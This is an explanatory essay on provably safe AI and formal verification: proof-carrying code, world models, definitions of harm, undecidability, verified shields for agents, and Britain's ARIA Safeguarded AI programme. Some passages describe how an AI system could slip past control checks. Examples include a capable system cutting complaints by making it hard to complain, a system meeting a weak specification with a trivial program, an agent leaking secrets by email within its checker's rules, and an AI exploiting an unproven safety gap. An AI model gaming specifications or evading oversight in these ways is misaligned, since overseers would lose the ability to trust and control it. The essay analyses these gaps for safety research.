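In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect that powerful systems in use will mostly not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks such as language models look too messy to verify. Networks would discover algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs attached. This builds on proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. They want secure hardware to check such proofs and block any program without one. Similar checks would control drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories.

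The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a complete checker for one proof language takes only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system can therefore supply the proof, as long as it cannot alter the checker.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same approach, describes a small demonstration. A network had learned to add numbers, and an automated tool turned its algorithm into Python code. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. The proof covers the Python program, and would cover the network too only if someone proved that both compute the same function.

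Nobody has turned a whole large language model into readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI system may need roughly human-level intelligence to write down everything it knows as code, and some researchers would consider that stage too late. They propose instead that other AI tools extract the algorithms from the network's weights.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

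*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but says that many papers substantially over-claim.

Dickson's main objection, also from 2024, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. For instance, engineers formally verified part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain design errors but could not prove that the rover would land safely.

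Dickson applies the objection to a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI system that verifies whether a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that to predict exactly how a new virus affects people, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years, starting from detailed measurements of it. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

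One reply is to restrict the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof requires a model of the machine and a list of forbidden sequences, but no model of the human body. But the guarantee does not cover a new pathogen that is missing from the list.

Another reply is to make the model conservative. Nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, so the model can include a range of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. But if the range is too wide, no system can meet the specification, just as no collision-avoidance system can protect a slow aircraft from a faster one that keeps turning towards it.

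Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the chance that the model is wrong. If this chance is at most *ε* at each step, a safety proof for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*

With *ε* = 0.001, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of *ε* has to come from measurement or judgement, not from the proof. Past measurements may stop applying, because powerful AI systems are likely to create unprecedented situations. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the world still fits the model and switching to a trusted backup system if it does not. They also suggest short-horizon guarantees that developers would have to renew.

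They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weak because an attacker only has to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan the system might choose. They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

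### A formula for harm

A specification such as "never give harmful advice" needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues outline one that gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is. An event causes harm if it meets two conditions:

- the utility of the outcome it causes is below a default level for that situation;
- a different event would have led to a better outcome.

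Suppose a chatbot recommends a drug and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.4. If the default utility is 0.7 and the patient would have reached 0.7 without the advice, the advice caused harm. If the patient would have ended up at 0.4 anyway, the advice caused no harm. If the default were 0.3, the advice would not count as harm under the definition, even if it made the patient worse off. Someone must therefore choose the default and the utilities, and the world model has to predict what would have happened without the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be challenging to use in a complex world model.

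Developers could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system might reduce complaints without reducing harm, for instance by making it difficult to complain. A network trained to recognise harm could serve as part of the specification, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that network's classifications, as with the network that defines a stop sign.

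Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using requirements that are stricter than necessary, such as that an AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a requirement avoids having to define harm, but it may rule out most of what makes the system useful. They argue that other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise their aims. That is largely true, but a proof cannot correct a formula that leaves out something important.

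### Checking outputs instead of weights

The verifier can sometimes analyse an AI system's outputs instead of the system itself. If it proves that each output meets the specification before anyone uses it, the guarantee holds however the system produced the output. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using language models to translate C programs into Rust. The specification would require the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The verifier would analyse only the translated program, so the language model's size would not matter.

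A runtime shield also checks outputs, but it must do so at every step, whereas a program needs only one proof before repeated use. Proving outputs safe suits code because code has an exact meaning. It is much harder for medical or political advice, whose effect depends on what people do with it.

Even for code, the check only detects violations of the stated requirements. A translated program could return all the right answers but take slightly longer for some passwords than for others, which can help an attacker guess them. A proof that it gives the same results as the original program would not rule this out.

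### What undecidability rules out

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe AI system, proving it safe would be impossible. Some critics support this conclusion with Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program ever outputs the word "launch". For any program *M*, we can write a new program that runs *M*, discards its output and then outputs "launch". The new program outputs "launch" exactly when *M* finishes, so the algorithm could also decide whether *M* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

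The theorem concerns algorithms that must work for every program, and verifying one fixed network is a different problem. For a ReLU network and a linear property, a complete verifier eventually reaches an answer. If the deployed network accepts only finitely many inputs and its program is deterministic, a computer could in principle try them all.

Developers can also design a system together with its proof, so they don't need an algorithm that can decide whether any given program is safe. Rice's theorem allows a checker that accepts only programs with a valid proof, which is sound but incomplete because it will reject some safe programs. Engineers have already produced such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan.

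Tegmark and Omohundro make nearly the opposite argument. They note that a computer has finitely many states, and conclude from a theorem by Kurt Gödel that if a safety property of such a system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system might find and exploit. Their conclusion is correct for a completely specified computer, because if the property holds, a list of all possible runs would prove it. But a computer with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, so even when a system is safe, the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find.

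The argument is even weaker for the physical world, because any model of it leaves some facts unspecified. If no proof of safety exists, safety fails in at least one world that fits the model, but that world may not be the real one.

The remaining difficulties are size and specification. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs is NP-complete, even in simplified versions. This result, like the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks, concerns only the worst case. The undecidability results for control loops and transformers assume that numbers or inputs can grow without limit. The practical obstacle is that current verifiers cannot handle an entire large language model over a useful set of inputs.

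### Formal results on language models and agents

Existing proofs cover either very small transformers or a small component alongside a large model. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running a network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Four numbers with 64 possible values each already give about 17 million inputs. The researchers used their understanding of the networks' inner workings to write shorter proofs, and a more accurate understanding led to tighter bounds. These proofs guarantee that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. They do not identify those inputs or cover the behavior of a system that uses the network.

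Corsi and colleagues, whose robots combine a large model with a small verified network, derive a limit on how often a shielded robot breaks its safety rules. Suppose the certified region makes up a share *c* of the small network's possible inputs, and at most a share *ρ* of that region is faulty. Let *D* be the highest density of the robot's visits to any part of the input space, where 1 would mean that it visits all parts equally often. The rate of violations is then at most

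*ρ* · *D* · *c*

With *ρ* = 0.5%, *c* = 80% and *D* = 10, the limit is 4%. If the robot spends most of its time in a few similar situations, *D* can be much larger and the limit may be useless. The limit also holds only with the verifier's stated confidence.

Developers can apply formal rules to software agents in a similar way. Suppose an agent has to send each command through a checker that blocks any attempt to change files outside one folder. If the checker is correct and the agent has no other way to act, an induction over the commands proves that no run breaks the rule, whatever language model the agent uses. The proof covers the whole system, but only for this one rule. The agent could still write harmful code inside the folder or, if the rules allow it to send email, reveal a secret.

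### AI now supplies proofs cheaply

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited an AI system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. By 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Many of these proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean relies on a small trusted core, and other programs can check its proofs independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

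Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies each step. AxiomProver has solved open research problems without help in about 24 hours. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems, each with a proof in Lean. The main result for each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) gives the cost as less than $2,000 per problem, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gives roughly $2,000 for all ten.

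Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs but was much less likely to help with models and specifications. AI does now help with proofs, which makes it more practical to verify control envelopes, barrier certificates and ordinary software. It helps less with a large network if every proof has to cover an exponential number of cases.

A poor specification can also become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could easily prove it. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Mathematicians can often notice such a gap by reading the statement of a theorem, but it would be harder to notice in a statement that an AI system is safe, because that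 statement would include an entire world model.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, also concludes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people write them and look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency, runs the programme with a budget of £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI does.

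Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI models had improved faster than expected. Ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, so ARIA cancelled a plan to fund a team to train specialised AI. Ammann, now the programme's director, writes that ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

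The first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the first round continue, including a project on medicine supply chains. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under the plan described in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

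Software avoids part of Dickson's objection because its behaviour follows rules that engineers can write down completely. In an earlier American programme, formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. According to ARIA (2026), such proofs confine a system's behaviour to its specification, which eliminates whole classes of attack. They do not prevent attacks that bypass the software, such as bribing an employee.

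Dickson also objected that a valid proof about a machine does not show that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. The machine in use could contain a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door, and someone who uses an AI system over the internet cannot inspect it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Ammann still lists the problem as open, because a regulator needs good reason to believe that a company's proof concerns the system the company actually runs.
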